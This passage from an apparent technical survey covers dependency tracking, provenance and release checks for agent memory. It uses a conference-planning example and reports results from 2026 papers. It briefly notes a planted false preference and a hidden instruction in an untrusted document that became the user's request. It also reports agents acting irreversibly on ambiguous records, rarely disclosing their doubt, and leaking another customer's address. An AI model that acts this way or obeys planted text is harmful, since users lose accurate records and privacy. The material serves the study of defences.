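Claims must also not support each other in a circle. Suppose the assistant books a vegetarian caterer because of C4, and a later step cites the booking as evidence for C4. Each claim now has a support set that stands only because the other claim does. To prevent this, a program starts from the original sources and counts a claim as standing only if it can reach the claim from them.

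### Five standings in the organizational cortex

*Toward a Compositional Knowledge Architecture for a Shared Organizational Cortex* (Miracle, Georgiou and colleagues, 2026) applies truth maintenance to a company's emails, reports and conversations. Its November 2026 design, the "organizational cortex", separates statements extracted from a single source, such as C1 and C2, from interpretations that no single source entails, such as C3. An extracted statement is either supported or not, while an interpretation has one of five standings.

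| Standing | How a claim gets it | How the system treats it in searches |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Someone writes it, or it regains support after a retraction. | Ranks it lower |
| Accepted | A user accepts it, or it passes an automatic rule. | Ranks it normally |
| Contested | It conflicts with another claim that is neither retracted nor superseded. | Ranks it lower; anyone using it must see the conflict |
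| Retracted | No support set is left, or a user rejects it. | Hides it but keeps it for audit |
| Superseded | A revised claim replaces it. | Hides it by default; readers can reach it from its successor |

The automatic rule accepts a claim if the system has found no conflict, the claim has never been retracted, and one of its support sets is intact and draws on at least two source documents. C3 would pass, since it rests on an email and an export. But the rule counts documents, so two copies of one source would also satisfy it.

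Most changes can be undone. A contested claim returns to its earlier standing if the conflicting claim is retracted or superseded, or if a user decides there was no real conflict. If the venue says its correction was meant for another hall, C3 regains its support, but its status returns only to "proposed" and a person has to accept it again. A claim that a user rejected stays retracted even if new support arrives.

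Retraction spreads to dependent claims, but conflict does not. Suppose the assistant has used C3 to conclude that the conference needs no overflow room. If C3 loses its support, the system retracts both C3 and the conclusion, because C3 was the conclusion's only premise. Suppose instead that a past customer writes that the hall cannot hold 85 people. The customer's claim comes from a different source, so it does not replace the venue's figure, and the system marks C3 as contested. The conclusion can remain accepted because C3 still has its support set.

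This stops one mistaken message from casting doubt on every conclusion downstream, but someone who reads only the conclusion that no overflow room is needed will not learn that its premise is in dispute.

The system can also miss conflicts. It compares a new interpretation with at most 20 similar ones in the same subject area, and it doesn't compare extracted statements with each other. If the venue says 120 and a customer says 80, the system doesn't record the disagreement until it affects an interpretation.

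An inference like C3 often rests on an assumption, here that the organiser will not set aside seats for staff. The system must look for evidence of each assumption, and if it finds none, it shows the assumption beside the claim. If it finds evidence, it adds the assumption to every support set. Losing the assumption later then causes the system to retract the claim. The system also reruns the original question when it retracts or contests a claim that someone retrieved in the past 30 days. For the conference, it would find that the hall is five seats short and write a new claim that supersedes C3.

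Miracle and colleagues tested how well their system ranked relevant material, but not whether it revises claims correctly. Over 272 questions, ranking proposed and contested claims lower raised the score from 0.421 to 0.453, where 1 is perfect, and the full design reached 0.481. They call these results preliminary because some of the supporting records were no longer available.

### The Transactional Research Ledger

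A correction may have to change several entries at once. If the program crashes after superseding C1 but before retracting C3, the record contradicts itself. Databases avoid this with transactions, which make either all of a set of changes or none. Kumar, Lagun and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch*, use the same method in their Transactional Research Ledger, a record for agents that run experiments and write papers. Each revision has four steps:

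1. The ledger makes a private copy of the record and applies the change to it.
2. It follows the links from the changed evidence and recalculates the status of every dependent claim, decision and sentence in the paper.
3. It checks the copy against a set of rules, for instance that every link leads to an existing entry and that no active decision cites withdrawn evidence.
4. If the copy passes and nobody else has changed the record in the meantime, the copy becomes the new record (a *commit*). Otherwise the ledger discards the copy (a *rollback*).

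The last condition matters when two agents work at the same time. In 500 trials, two writers started from the same version. The ledger lost one update every time when it kept only the latest save, but kept both every time when it used the check and a second attempt.

The ledger extends the rule for support sets:

c is live ⇔ every member of some support set is live, and every required premise and other dependency is live

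A required premise appears in every support set for the claim, as C2 does for C3. "Other dependencies" include the script that counted the registrations. The script is not evidence that the hall is big enough, but a bug in it would be a reason to recheck C3. When new evidence replaces old, the old links do not carry over, so someone has to establish that the new evidence supports the claim.

Kumar and colleagues tested these rules on 300 synthetic research projects. A program generated all the dependencies, so they knew the right answer for each of the 815 times evidence was withdrawn.

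| Method | Invalid claims found | Valid claims wrongly withdrawn | Invalid sentences still approved for the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single links, any one of which suffices | 20.5% | 0% | 78.7% |
| Withdraw everything downstream | 100% | 7.0% | 0% |
| Support sets | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Withdrawing everything downstream wrongly removed 30.3% of the claims that still had an alternative support set. Single links failed badly because they cannot represent claims that need two or more pieces of evidence together, and many of the synthetic claims were of this kind. The size of the gap therefore depends on an arbitrary mix of claims. The perfect score for support sets shows only that the software implements its rules correctly.

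Kumar and colleagues then damaged the recorded dependencies, again in synthetic projects, and measured how much protection remained.

| Damage to the record | Invalid claims found | Invalid sentences still approved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| 5% of links missing | 90.3% | 17.2% |
| 10% missing | 84.5% | 24.2% |
| 30% missing | 62.3% | 54.7% |
| 50% missing | 39.5% | 80.9% |
| Half of the joint requirements flattened | 54.1% | 45.4% |
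| All flattened | 40.4% | 57.1% |
| 10% spurious links | 74.6% | 23.4% |
| 30% spurious links | 38.0% | 61.2% |

In the conference record, if the link from C3 to C1 is *missing*, the venue's correction never reaches C3 or anything built on it, which is why losing a few links does so much harm. *Flattening* records C1 and C2 as independent reasons for C3, so C3 would still be accepted if either were withdrawn. A *spurious* link might make the venue's parking map a sufficient reason for C3, so C3 would be accepted for as long as the map was.

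The ledger cannot detect links that nobody recorded. In another synthetic test, with 40% of the links missing, the ledger showed no invalid claims still in use, but the true figure was 40.7%.

Better revision rules would not solve this. Kumar and colleagues programmed versions of Doyle's and de Kleer's methods and ran them on 3,600 synthetic events. Both methods matched the reference answer every time, while the ledger matched it 3,551 times. The ledger's advantage over them is that it saves changes safely.

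The evidence from real research is limited. Kumar and colleagues tested the ledger on 13 genuine corrections to scientific software, one of which changed a p-value from 0.044 to 0.021. In all 13 cases, the ledger withdrew support from the affected claim and restored it once the new result had been checked. But the developers had written the links between claims and evidence themselves, so the exercise did not test whether an agent would have recorded them.

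### Grounded Continuation

*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tracks dependencies in conversations. A language model, the interpreter, classifies each utterance as one or more of eight operations. Ordinary code then applies these operations to a *dependency map*, which stores each claim's premises and whether the claim is active, weakened, abandoned or resolved.

| Operation | Effect on the map | Example |
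|---|---|---|
| Observe | Adds an active claim | "The hall seats 120." |
| Hypothesize | Adds a claim with links to its premises | "Then everyone should fit." |
| Support | Links a claim to further evidence | "The floor plan shows 120 chairs too." |
| Undermine | Weakens a claim | "That plan may be out of date." |
| Revise | Abandons a claim | "The venue was wrong about 120." |
| Expand awareness | Adds a new possibility | "There is a larger hall as well." |
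| Resolve | Marks a claim as settled | "Agreed, we'll take the larger hall." |
| Question | Adds an open question | "Why did the figure change?" |

Before the assistant states a claim, the code finds the claim's entry in the map and follows its links to every premise it depends on, directly or indirectly. The claim passes only if all those premises are active or resolved. The code can also follow the links in reverse to list everything that depends on a withdrawn premise. Neither search needs a language model, and each takes time at most proportional to the size of the map.

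He and colleagues prove that the first search accepts a claim exactly when every premise in its recorded chain is in good standing. They also prove that the reverse search finds exactly the claims with a recorded path to the withdrawn premise, and that removing these leaves active claims that do not conflict according to the map. The proofs take the map as given, so they do not cover premises the interpreter left out or statements it matched to the wrong entry.

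Each claim has only one list of premises and fails if any of them fails, so extra evidence can make a claim more likely to fail. If the assistant bases C3 on C1 and C2 and later adds the reserve hall as further support, C3 still fails when the first hall's figure changes.

**Results from structured updates.** In the main runs, the code received each change in a structured form taken from the test itself, which ruled out interpreter mistakes. ReviseQA has 930 logic problems, each with seven successive edits to the premises. The other test, FactConsolidation, presents a long list of numbered facts and asks for current values. Later facts replace 35–40% of those in the list. Some questions need one fact and others need several linked together. The table gives accuracy for the smallest and the strongest of five models.

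| Test | Model | Full text | Retrieval | Dependency map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReviseQA, all seven edits right | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8% | 14.9% | 20.2% |
| | GPT-4o | 16.1% | 24.2% | 34.8% |
| Single facts | Qwen2.5-7B | 38.3% | 46.3% | 97.5% |
| | GPT-4o | 40.0% | 95.0% | 97.8% |
| Linked facts | Qwen2.5-7B | 5.5% | 4.0% | 64.2% |
| | GPT-4o | 6.0% | 13.0% | 73.8% |

(On the last two tests, GPT-4o read the full text only for the shortest lists, and Qwen's copy of the longer lists was cut to fit.)

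Not all of this improvement comes from tracking revisions. When He and colleagues removed the superseded facts but kept the ordinary retrieval method, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 98.0% on single facts, but only from 6.5% to 22.8% on linked facts. Following the links between facts raised accuracy on linked facts to 71.5%. On ReviseQA, the retrieval method was already searching the revised text, so the map's advantage there probably comes from picking out the relevant premises.

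The map also kept prompts to an average of 97 to 174 tokens on FactConsolidation, compared with 753 to 811 for retrieval and up to 114,500 for the full text.

**Results from raw text.** In separate runs, GPT-4o acted as the interpreter and extracted every change from the text. On ReviseQA, it removed the outdated premise in 4,355 of the 4,361 edits that required this. Accuracy over all seven edits stayed within two percentage points of the structured runs. On the two shorter lists of facts, the three models tested stayed within 1.5 points. Both tests use short, explicit statements, so the changes are unusually easy to extract.

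The third test, BEAM, uses long open-ended conversations and has no structured version. On questions where some of the evidence had been revised during the conversation, the map scored 0.249 out of 1 and retrieval scored 0.202. On questions where the evidence still stood, the map scored 0.347 and retrieval scored 0.353. Over all questions, the averages were 0.323 for the map, 0.306 for retrieval and 0.213 for the conversation itself, cut to fit each model's input limit. The map's advantage appears on the questions with revised evidence, as expected, but it is much smaller than on the structured tests. He and colleagues used the map to decide which questions had revised evidence, so its errors affect the comparison.

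### Revision is only as good as the recorded dependencies

These results suggest that extraction is the weak step. In another test, the reverse search was given correct links and found every affected step in all 64 cases, while a search that looked only one link away got 13 right. GPT-4o without any map also got all 64 right when given only the relevant chain of steps, and 61 when given the whole case file. Working out the consequences of a correction is fairly easy once the dependencies are written down.

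Recovering the dependencies from ordinary talk is harder. He and colleagues wrote a 13-turn conversation in which three engineers trace a software failure. The engineers first blame an overloaded cache for failed logins, then notice that the error codes don't fit, and finally realise that repeated logins are overloading the cache. On the four turns where the status of a claim or the range of possibilities changed, Claude Sonnet 4 identified exactly the right operations 30% of the time and GPT-4o 50%, even with the current map in the prompt. This was only one short conversation, and both models are old, so current models may do much better. But missing such a change is the most damaging error an interpreter can make, and memory systems have a similar problem when they fail to store an update.

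None of the three designs has been tested on dependencies that an agent recorded during real work. Until such tests exist, it seems sensible, when in doubt, to add a premise to an existing support set rather than create a new one. If the assistant adds an irrelevant email to {C1, C2}, the worst result is an unnecessary recheck when someone withdraws that email. If the assistant records the email as a separate support set, C3 can remain accepted after all its real evidence is gone.

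### Claims that expire

Some claims lose their support without any new evidence. Suppose the venue is holding the larger hall only until 15 March. On 16 March, R no longer supports C3, even though no correction has arrived and no email has changed. A program that revises claims only when a message arrives will leave C3 accepted.

The designs above provide little support for revising claims when the evidence changes. The organizational cortex stores when a source made an observation and when the system extracted it, but has no status for expired claims. The ledger labels claims "stale" when they have lost a dependency, regardless of how recent they are. Zep, one of the memory systems in the HaluMem comparison, tracks the period in which a fact is valid, but according to He and colleagues, it does not trace how a change in that fact's validity affects conclusions drawn from it.

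One solution is to treat the deadline as a premise. The support set {R, C2} becomes {R, C2, "the hold has not ended"}, and a timer withdraws the third member at midnight on 15 March. The program then handles expiry like any other loss of support. If the venue extends the hold, the assistant adds a new premise with the new date.

C2 needs different treatment because it includes its own date. It will always be true that 85 people had registered by noon on 2 March. C3 is worded in the same way, so it doesn't go out of date as the count rises either. But an assistant that uses C3 to answer "Is there room for everyone?" on 20 March is making a new claim about the present from an old count.

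How long the old count remains good enough depends on the margin and the rate of change. The larger hall has 65 seats to spare. If about ten people register each day, the hall will be full in six and a half days, so the assistant should count again by 8 March. At one registration a day, the same count would be good enough for about two months. A single time limit for all claims would be too long for the first case or too short for the second.

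When a recount is due, the claim about the present should go back to "proposed", since the old count no longer establishes it but nothing has shown it to be false. The dated claims stay "accepted", and the assistant can still use them to report how registrations have grown.

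## Checking a claim before it is stated

After the venue's correction, the planning record is accurate about the hall, and C5 lists the hall's capacity as 80 with chairs in rows. A reply that draws on this record can still be wrong, because the model may invent a figure, leave out "in rows", or present C4, the guess about vegetarian catering, as the organiser's request.

A model can read the right entry just before answering and still contradict it. Ren (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, altered a table of populations so that Egypt had 12 inhabitants, then asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether Egypt or Yemen had more. The model looked up both figures (12 and 25,252,000) and answered "Egypt" in all three trials. Starting the question with "According to the table below" made no difference. Egypt does have more people than Yemen in reality, but the answer didn't follow the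 table. This kind of error is harmful in maintained state, because the record may be the only place that shows a recent change.

### Roles, and the bar on promoting guesses

He and Yu's release check compares a draft with the agent's record, in which every entry has a role that reflects how it arose. The check covers statements about the agent, its user and the parties they deal with. It covers C4 because C4 is about what the organiser wants.

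| Group | Role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Observed event | A badge scanner logs a speaker's arrival. |
| | Attributed report | The venue wrote that the hall seats 80 in rows. |
| Derived | Deterministic derivation | A script counts 85 registrations. |
| | Memory interpretation | Several messages suggest that the organiser prefers morning sessions. |
| | Recorded belief | Someone with the authority to do so endorses that interpretation. |
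| Unverified | Model prior | Conferences like this one usually serve vegetarian food. |
| | Unverified retrieval | A web page lists the organiser's tastes. |
| | Probabilistic interpretation | A model judges that a message sounds impatient. |
| | Hypothesis | C4 |

An entry's role never changes. The system can only add a new entry that links back to the old one, and a policy limits the new entry's role. For example, if the old entry is a signed email from the venue, the new one can be an attributed report but not an observation, because the signature doesn't show that anyone counted the seats. If the old entry is an idea from the model's training, the new one can be marked as a hypothesis.

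The most important limit concerns the entries that a new entry depends on. If D is the set of these entries, then

some member of D is unverified ⇒ the new entry is neither an observed event nor an attributed report

Even one guess among ten good sources triggers this rule. The rule would have stopped the routine in He and Yu's example that turned a hidden statement in an untrusted document into the user's own request.

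However, the rule does not cover the derived roles. Whether a guess may be used in an interpretation depends on the policy. If a lax policy let the assistant combine C4 with the organiser's question about catering costs, the assistant might produce the interpretation that the organiser prefers vegetarian food, which would give the guess a more trusted role.

### Three statuses and three flags

To check a statement, the system turns it into a structured query and looks for supporting entries among those the recipient is allowed to see. It then assigns the statement one of three statuses and can add flags.

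| Result | Meaning | What the reply may contain |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The entries meet the policy's standard of evidence. | The claim and its source |
| Unknown | No visible entry gives enough support. | That there is no recorded evidence, but never that the claim is false |
| Unavailable | A necessary entry is erased, sealed, lost or unreadable. | That the information is unavailable, if the policy allows it |
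| Flag: conflicted | Current entries disagree. | The disagreement, or no answer |
| Flag: stale | Entries exist, but not for the time in question. | The claim with its date, or no answer |
| Flag: withheld | Relevant entries exist that the recipient may not see. | A neutral reply that does not confirm they exist |

A claim often has both a status and a flag. If two well-sourced reports put the same person in different cities, each claim has the status "supported" and the flag "conflicted". A permission that expired last month has the status "unknown" and the flag "stale".

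The withheld flag needs care because a refusal can reveal that the information exists. For example, "Access to your medical records is denied" confirms that there are medical records. Where their existence must stay secret, the system gives the same neutral reply whether the information is unknown, unavailable or withheld, but then an honest user can't tell a missing record from a restricted one.

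### Draft, check, revise

The check runs as a loop:

1. The model writes a draft, using only entries that the recipient may see.
2. The system splits the draft into statements and turns each one into a query.
3. It finds the status and flags for each query.
4. It releases a factual statement only if the statement exactly matches a supporting entry, includes the required qualifiers and is suitable for this recipient. The record must also be unchanged since the model read it. If it has changed, the system repeats the check on the new version or, where the policy allows, dates the statement with a phrase such as "As of the preceding session".
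5. If a statement fails, the system can send the model a short reason and ask for a revision, which goes back to step 2.

Suppose the organiser asks for an update on 10 March and the model drafts this reply: "The hall seats 80, 85 people have registered, and I'll order the vegetarian catering you wanted." A system that checks every claim in the draft, not only those about the user, gets the following results.

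| Statement | Result | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| The hall seats 80. | Supported only for chairs in rows | Restore "in rows" and name the venue as the source. |
| 85 people have registered. | Unknown and stale, because the count dates from 2 March | Add the date. |
| The organiser wanted vegetarian catering. | Unknown, because C4 is only a hypothesis | Remove the claim and ask. |

The revised reply might be: "The venue gives the hall's capacity as 80 with chairs in rows. By noon on 2 March, 85 people had registered. I have no record of what catering you want. Would you like vegetarian food?"

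The final question passes because it asserts nothing, but a question can still contain a claim. "When should the vegetarian buffet you wanted arrive?" presupposes C4, and a system that skips questions would release it. He and Yu acknowledge that the splitting step can miss such hidden assumptions. Having software fill in fixed templates avoids the problem only for the fields the templates cover.

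They also prove that every statement the loop releases meets the conditions in step 4. The proof assumes that the system finds all the relevant statements in the draft and that each part of the check works correctly. These are the hardest things to achieve with ordinary language.

### The 24 hand-written cases

He and Yu tested a working version of the check on 24 cases they wrote themselves. In 19 of them, releasing the statement without qualification would be unsafe. These include a false preference planted in a web page, several copies of one source, an expired permission, a preference the user has since corrected, and a record that changes between drafting and release. In the other five, the record supports the statement and the system should release it.

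The check was compared with two simple rules. One releases everything, including raw retrieved text and the model's own ideas. The other uses only the label on a claim's source to decide whether to release the claim.

| Rule | Unsafe statements released | Supported statements released |
|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 19 of 19 | 5 of 5 |
| Check source labels | 18 of 19 | 5 of 5 |
| Full check | 0 of 19 | 5 of 5 |

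The full check blocked 17 of the 19 unsafe statements. The other two involved conflicting reports, and for those it described the conflict. Source labels did badly because a label doesn't show whether a claim has expired, whether a newer claim has replaced it, or whether two sources are really one.

The perfect score shows only that the code follows its specification. The test used no language model, and every case was already in structured form, so it skipped the splitting step. The code also received a list of original sources for each claim, so it did not have to trace them through a provenance graph. Neither comparison rule resembles a good existing system. He and Yu describe a larger test with real agents but have not yet run it. They say that the design would fail if splitting missed too many claims, if the check blocked too many valid answers, or if a simpler rule did equally well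 with fewer resources.

### Releasing part of an answer

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) describes a release check that a language model can run on free text. The model splits an answer into claims and scores how strongly the retrieved evidence supports or contradicts each one. A claim counts as supported if only its support score is high, contradicted if only its contradiction score is high, contested if both are high, and unknown if neither is.

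Claims can have different weights. If S is the share of the answer's weight in supported claims and C is the share in contradicted or contested claims, then

the system releases the answer ⇔ S ≥ a and C ≤ b

In the best-performing setting, a was 0.5 and b was 0.05. This rule is good at stopping contradictions but lets some guesses through. Suppose a draft contains C4 and two supported claims, all of equal weight. Only two of the three claims are supported, so S = 0.67. Nothing contradicts C4, so C = 0, and the system releases all three.

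A further step can remove C4. The system searches for the set of claims with the greatest total weight that satisfies a list of rules, rather than accepting or rejecting the whole answer. One rule can require every claim to be supported. In an invented medical example, the answer contains a diagnosis, a drug, a dose frequency, an allergy check and a follow-up schedule. The evidence contradicts the allergy check and doesn't support the schedule, so the system removes both. The drug has good support, but ordering it requires a successful allergy check, so the system removes it too. The system then releases the diagnosis and the dose frequency, but the reader can't tell which drug the frequency applies to. The rules therefore also need to specify which claims make sense only together.

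Koomullil tested the release rule, without this further step, on answers to questions that require facts from several passages. In 264 of the answers, a model had changed one claim so that it contradicted the evidence. Another 203 answers were unchanged.

| Check | Altered answers blocked | Unchanged answers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Support and contradiction (a = 0.5) | 100% | 6.4% |
| Contradiction only | 97.7% | 4.4% |
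| Text similarity, at a high threshold | 99.2% | 23.2% |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 29.2% | 26.1% |

The much simpler check for contradictions came close to the full method. It missed about six altered answers but wrongly blocked about four fewer unchanged ones. Raising a to 0.9 made the full method block 22.7% of the unchanged answers. When the scoring model was given the passages one at a time instead of together, the method wrongly blocked 35.0% of the unchanged answers, because no single passage supported a claim that combined facts from two.

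The 100% is probably too high. Koomullil kept only the altered claims that a majority of three models classified as real contradictions. One of those models, GPT-5, then scored the claims in the check. The test also contained no planted guesses like C4, which the evidence neither supports nor contradicts.

### Answers with a machine-checked proof

All these checks depend on a model or a set of rules to judge whether a statement follows from the record. For questions about data, a system can require a formal proof. Ren's system, EG-VAR, does this with Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. It works as follows:

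1. A model translates the question into a formal statement with a blank for the answer.
2. Tools look up values or calculate totals, and ordinary software records each result as a premise. The model can't create such a premise itself.
3. Rules prepared for each table specify what its entries mean, for instance that the "name" column identifies the crater in each row.
4. The model fills in the blank and proposes a proof. If the kernel rejects the proof, the model can revise it a limited number of times, after which the system abstains.

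If the question is which crater in a table has the largest diameter and the tool returns "Cleopatra", the model can't name a more famous crater instead, because no proof of that answer would pass the check.

Each piece of evidence has one of four grades: verified, supported, plausible or speculative. A grade can go down, for example when data become outdated, but never up, and a conclusion can't have a higher grade than its weakest premise. If C4 is speculative, the number of vegetarian meals calculated from it is speculative too, even if the arithmetic is exact.

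The kernel checks only that the conclusion follows from the premises. Before the venue's correction, it would have accepted a proof that 85 people fit into 120 seats.

Ren compared the system with ordinary use of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 120 questions about real tables. Two further sets of 20 questions used tables with altered values, like the one that gave Egypt 12 inhabitants. Some alterations were extreme, while others changed a value by only 10–25%.

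| Method | Real tables (of 120) | Extreme changes (of 20) | Small changes (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table in the prompt, no tools | 107 | 16 | 10 |
| Any available tool | 113 | 16 | 18 |
| Tools approved for that table | 114 | 16 | 18 |
| Machine-checked proof | 120 | 20 | 20 |

Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, answered all 40 questions about altered tables correctly with ordinary tools. Models therefore differ in how often they override a table, and a more capable model is not necessarily more faithful.

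The system earned its perfect scores on questions that an automated process had already translated into formal statements, so it only had to prove the answers. This helped with at least one of the six questions that account for its lead over ordinary tool use. When asked "which time" had the lowest local magnitude, the model with tools answered 08:36, but the reference answer was a date. The formal statement specified a date, so the proof system could not misread the question.

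### Errors in translating language into logic

Ren then had the model translate the same 120 questions itself.

| Outcome | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 101 | 105 |
| Ambiguous question | 5 | 5 |
| Error in the benchmark's own answer | 2 | 2 |
| Mistranslated question | 4 | 2 |
| Abstained | 3 | 6 |
| Gave up | 5 | 0 |

Mistranslation accounts for only 3.3% of Sonnet's results and 1.7% of Opus's. On the same questions, Sonnet with ordinary approved tools answered 114 correctly and 6 wrongly. The complete proof system answered 13 fewer correctly but made slightly fewer clear errors. This comparison is rough because only the proof system's results had a separate category for ambiguous questions. The proof system's advantage is clearer on the tables with extreme changes, where it answered all 20 questions correctly, compared with 16 for the model with tools.

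Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (*SoK*, 2026) explain in a survey of formal methods in fact-checking that a proof guarantees the formula the checker received, not the sentence a person wrote. If the translation is wrong, the result is a "confidently wrong certificate", which is worse than no certificate because readers are less likely to question it. Koomullil makes the same limit explicit by listing the language judgements each proof relies on as named assumptions, each of which needs its own evidence.

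Proofs are most useful where the translation is simple. Kekatos and colleagues cite VeriFin, which checks financial claims against companies' filings with an automatic solver. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while other methods accepted 6 to 92.

A true answer can mislead even when the translation is correct. Suppose the organiser asks on 20 March whether there is a hall for everyone, and the assistant replies that the venue's larger hall seats 150. The claim is true and easy to prove, but the organiser will infer that the hall is available, and the venue was holding it only until 15 March.

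### Showing the basis for a claim

Readers can judge a released claim more easily if they can see what supports it. Kekatos and colleagues, who use "warrant" in a similarly broad sense, write that automated fact-checkers usually don't tell readers which document settled the question, what would have changed the verdict, or whether the same claim in different words would have received the same verdict. For C5, the assistant could cover the first two points in a sentence by citing the venue's email of 6 March and noting that a later correction would replace it.

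For a human reader, a link to the exact passage is probably the best option. Under their professional code, fact-checkers should give sources "in enough detail that readers can replicate" the check. A reader can compare one sentence from an email with the claim in seconds, but a link to a 40-page contract is much less useful.

A status phrase, such as "according to the venue" or "I have no record of this", conveys less, but readers can see it without opening anything. Software should choose the phrase from the claim's recorded status, as He and Yu's templates do, because a model that can invent a venue's capacity can also falsely describe it as "confirmed".

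When the reader is another program, a machine-readable label is more reliable than phrases that the program has to interpret. Morrison (2026), in *Substrate-Provenance Annotation Grammar for Large-Language-Model Output*, proposes a format for such labels. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that expires in February 2027, and not a standard. In this format, C4 might look like this:

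```
{
  "assertion": "The organiser wants vegetarian catering.",
  "provenance": { "substrate_class": "unverified-inference" }
}
```

Other labels name the kind of source that backed the claim, along with an optional time and an identifier for repeating the lookup. They cover only seven kinds of source, most of them from software work, such as a file, a text search or a project's version history. Another label, "decayed-to-uncertainty", marks claims that the system tried to confirm with evidence that was too old by the time it answered. This label would suit the claim that 85 people are registered now.

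The receiving program can require a minimum number of different kinds of source. Morrison suggests two for claims that affect only the recipient's own records and three for claims that lead to outside actions, such as a payment. This doesn't ensure that the sources are independent, since searching a file and reading the same file count as two kinds.

The system that makes a claim also writes its label, so it can fabricate the label. Morrison therefore forbids recipients from treating a label as evidence. A label counts towards the threshold of three only if the recipient repeats the lookup and confirms the earlier result.

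### Requests that rest on an assumption

A user's request can also contain an unverified claim. In linguistic terms, "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" presupposes that exactly one reservation matches. If a search reports two matches but displays only one, an agent that cancels the displayed reservation may cancel the wrong person's flight.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, propose a standard for when an agent may act. Every assumption behind the action must be in one of three states before the user loses the chance to object:

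- **Settled:** what the agent has seen shows that the assumption is true. If E is the set of situations consistent with everything the agent has seen, the assumption must hold in all of E.
- **Resolved:** the agent has asked, and the user has confirmed the assumption or authorised the action anyway.
- **Disclosed:** the agent has told the user about the doubt while it is still possible to undo the action.

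Suppose the organiser writes, "Order the catering we agreed on", but the record contains only C4. The assistant can search the correspondence for an agreement. If it finds none, it can ask the organiser, or place a cancellable order and immediately tell them that it found no agreement.

Zhao and colleagues tested agents on 16 kinds of request, such as the flight cancellation, and varied what the search returned. They ran 36 earlier models and, separately, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models, the newest available to them in October 2026. The actions were irreversible, so an agent that found two matching records should have asked before acting.

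| What the search returns | Earlier models that acted (average) | Newest models that acted (range) |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first of two, with the limit stated only in the tool's description | 84% | 38–81% |
| The first of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
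| Both records | 20% | 0% |

Many earlier models acted even when the search reported a second record, and most could state the count correctly when asked separately. When the search gave a count, the newest models always opened the second record and then never acted. When the search gave no sign of a second record, they acted almost as often as when only one existed.

Improving the model cannot solve that last problem. Zhao and colleagues prove that if everything the agent can look up is the same whether one record matches or two, the agent must act equally often in both cases before it asks its first question. An instruction to act only on what the user had clearly authorised reduced how often earlier models acted from 54% to 9% when the search gave a count, but it also made most of them much less likely to act when there was only one record.

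Agents were better at checking a user's claim about the record they were going to change. In one request, the user asked the agent to delete a folder and added "It is empty", although the folder's record showed one item. The 27 earlier models that reliably acted when the claim was true acted on the false claim 28% of the time on average, compared with 67% when the user made no claim. But adding "There is only one" to the requests with two matching records raised the rate of acting from 65% to 78% among 18 reliable models. The earlier models seem to have checked claims about the record they were going to change but trusted claims about other records.

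When 13 earlier models had a tool for undoing the action, those that had previously held back acted more often. The models rarely told the user about the doubt. Of the 12 that acted after seeing a count of two, 11 disclosed it in at most half of those cases.

A system can also have separate software approve each action. In Koomullil's design, the model only proposes an action, and a program checks conditions that people wrote in advance. For example, an agent may delete a draft only if the file exists, is more than 30 days old, belongs to the user and is in a permitted folder. In a test on a simulated file system, the program blocked 67% of planted unsafe actions and no legitimate ones, while a list of forbidden commands blocked 28% of the unsafe actions. The program fell short of the 95% target because the written conditions did not cover every unsafe action.

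### Lookups that reveal or hide the doubt

Tools often omit the evidence an agent would need to notice a false assumption. Zhao and colleagues reviewed the code of 418 lookup tools, including many in common use. Some of the tools in actual agent software limit the number of results they return, and about two in five of those do not indicate when there are more.

To measure the harm, they used a test in which agents handle requests from a shop's customers. They added a second customer with the same name and postcode to 87 tasks, and ran 13 earlier models with four versions of the lookup. The results below are for simulated customers who knew their own street address. Results for the first three versions are averages over the two orders in which the customers can appear in the database.

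| Lookup | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's data | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the first match | 12.9% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| Returns both matches | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Returns both, with addresses partly hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| Requires a street address and returns only the matching account | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

With no second customer, the agents completed 66.0% of the tasks, so requiring the address did not lower the completion rate. Partly hiding the addresses prevented most of the errors but created a new leak, because the agents read out both options so that the customer could choose. In nearly two thirds of the relevant conversations, they named the other customer's street.

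The last row has two zeros because the lookup is designed never to return the other account to a customer who gives the right address. The zeros would not hold if a dishonest caller gave someone else's address, so a real shop would also need to verify customers' identities.

Even the two newest models in this test still needed a better lookup. They changed the wrong account in about one conversation in five when the other customer came first and the lookup returned only one match. Asking the customer helped only if the answer distinguished the accounts. Of the 14 changes these models made to the wrong account after questioning whether it was the right one, ten followed an answer that fitted both customers, and none followed an answer that identified the account.

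## How grounded output compares with plain confident output

Recording sources, tracking dependencies and checking claims take more time and computing power than simply answering. They also usually make a system decline more questions, while a model that skips these steps always gives an answer. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how much it improves the answers and how much harm a wrong answer does.

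### A fair comparison

A fair test gives every version of a system the same model, questions and computing budget, and adds one thing at a time.

| Version | What it adds | What the change from the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | – | (Starting point: what the model knows, plus lucky guesses) |
| Plain answers that may decline | Permission to say "I don't know" | Whether the model recognises its weak answers |
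| Retrieval alone | Relevant documents in the prompt | The value of having the evidence |
| Retrieval with source tags | The author and date of each passage | The value of provenance that the model can read |
| Full system | Standings, support sets, admission and release checks | The value of the checks themselves |

From the second row on, every version may decline. Otherwise a gain from declining could look like a gain from the evidence.

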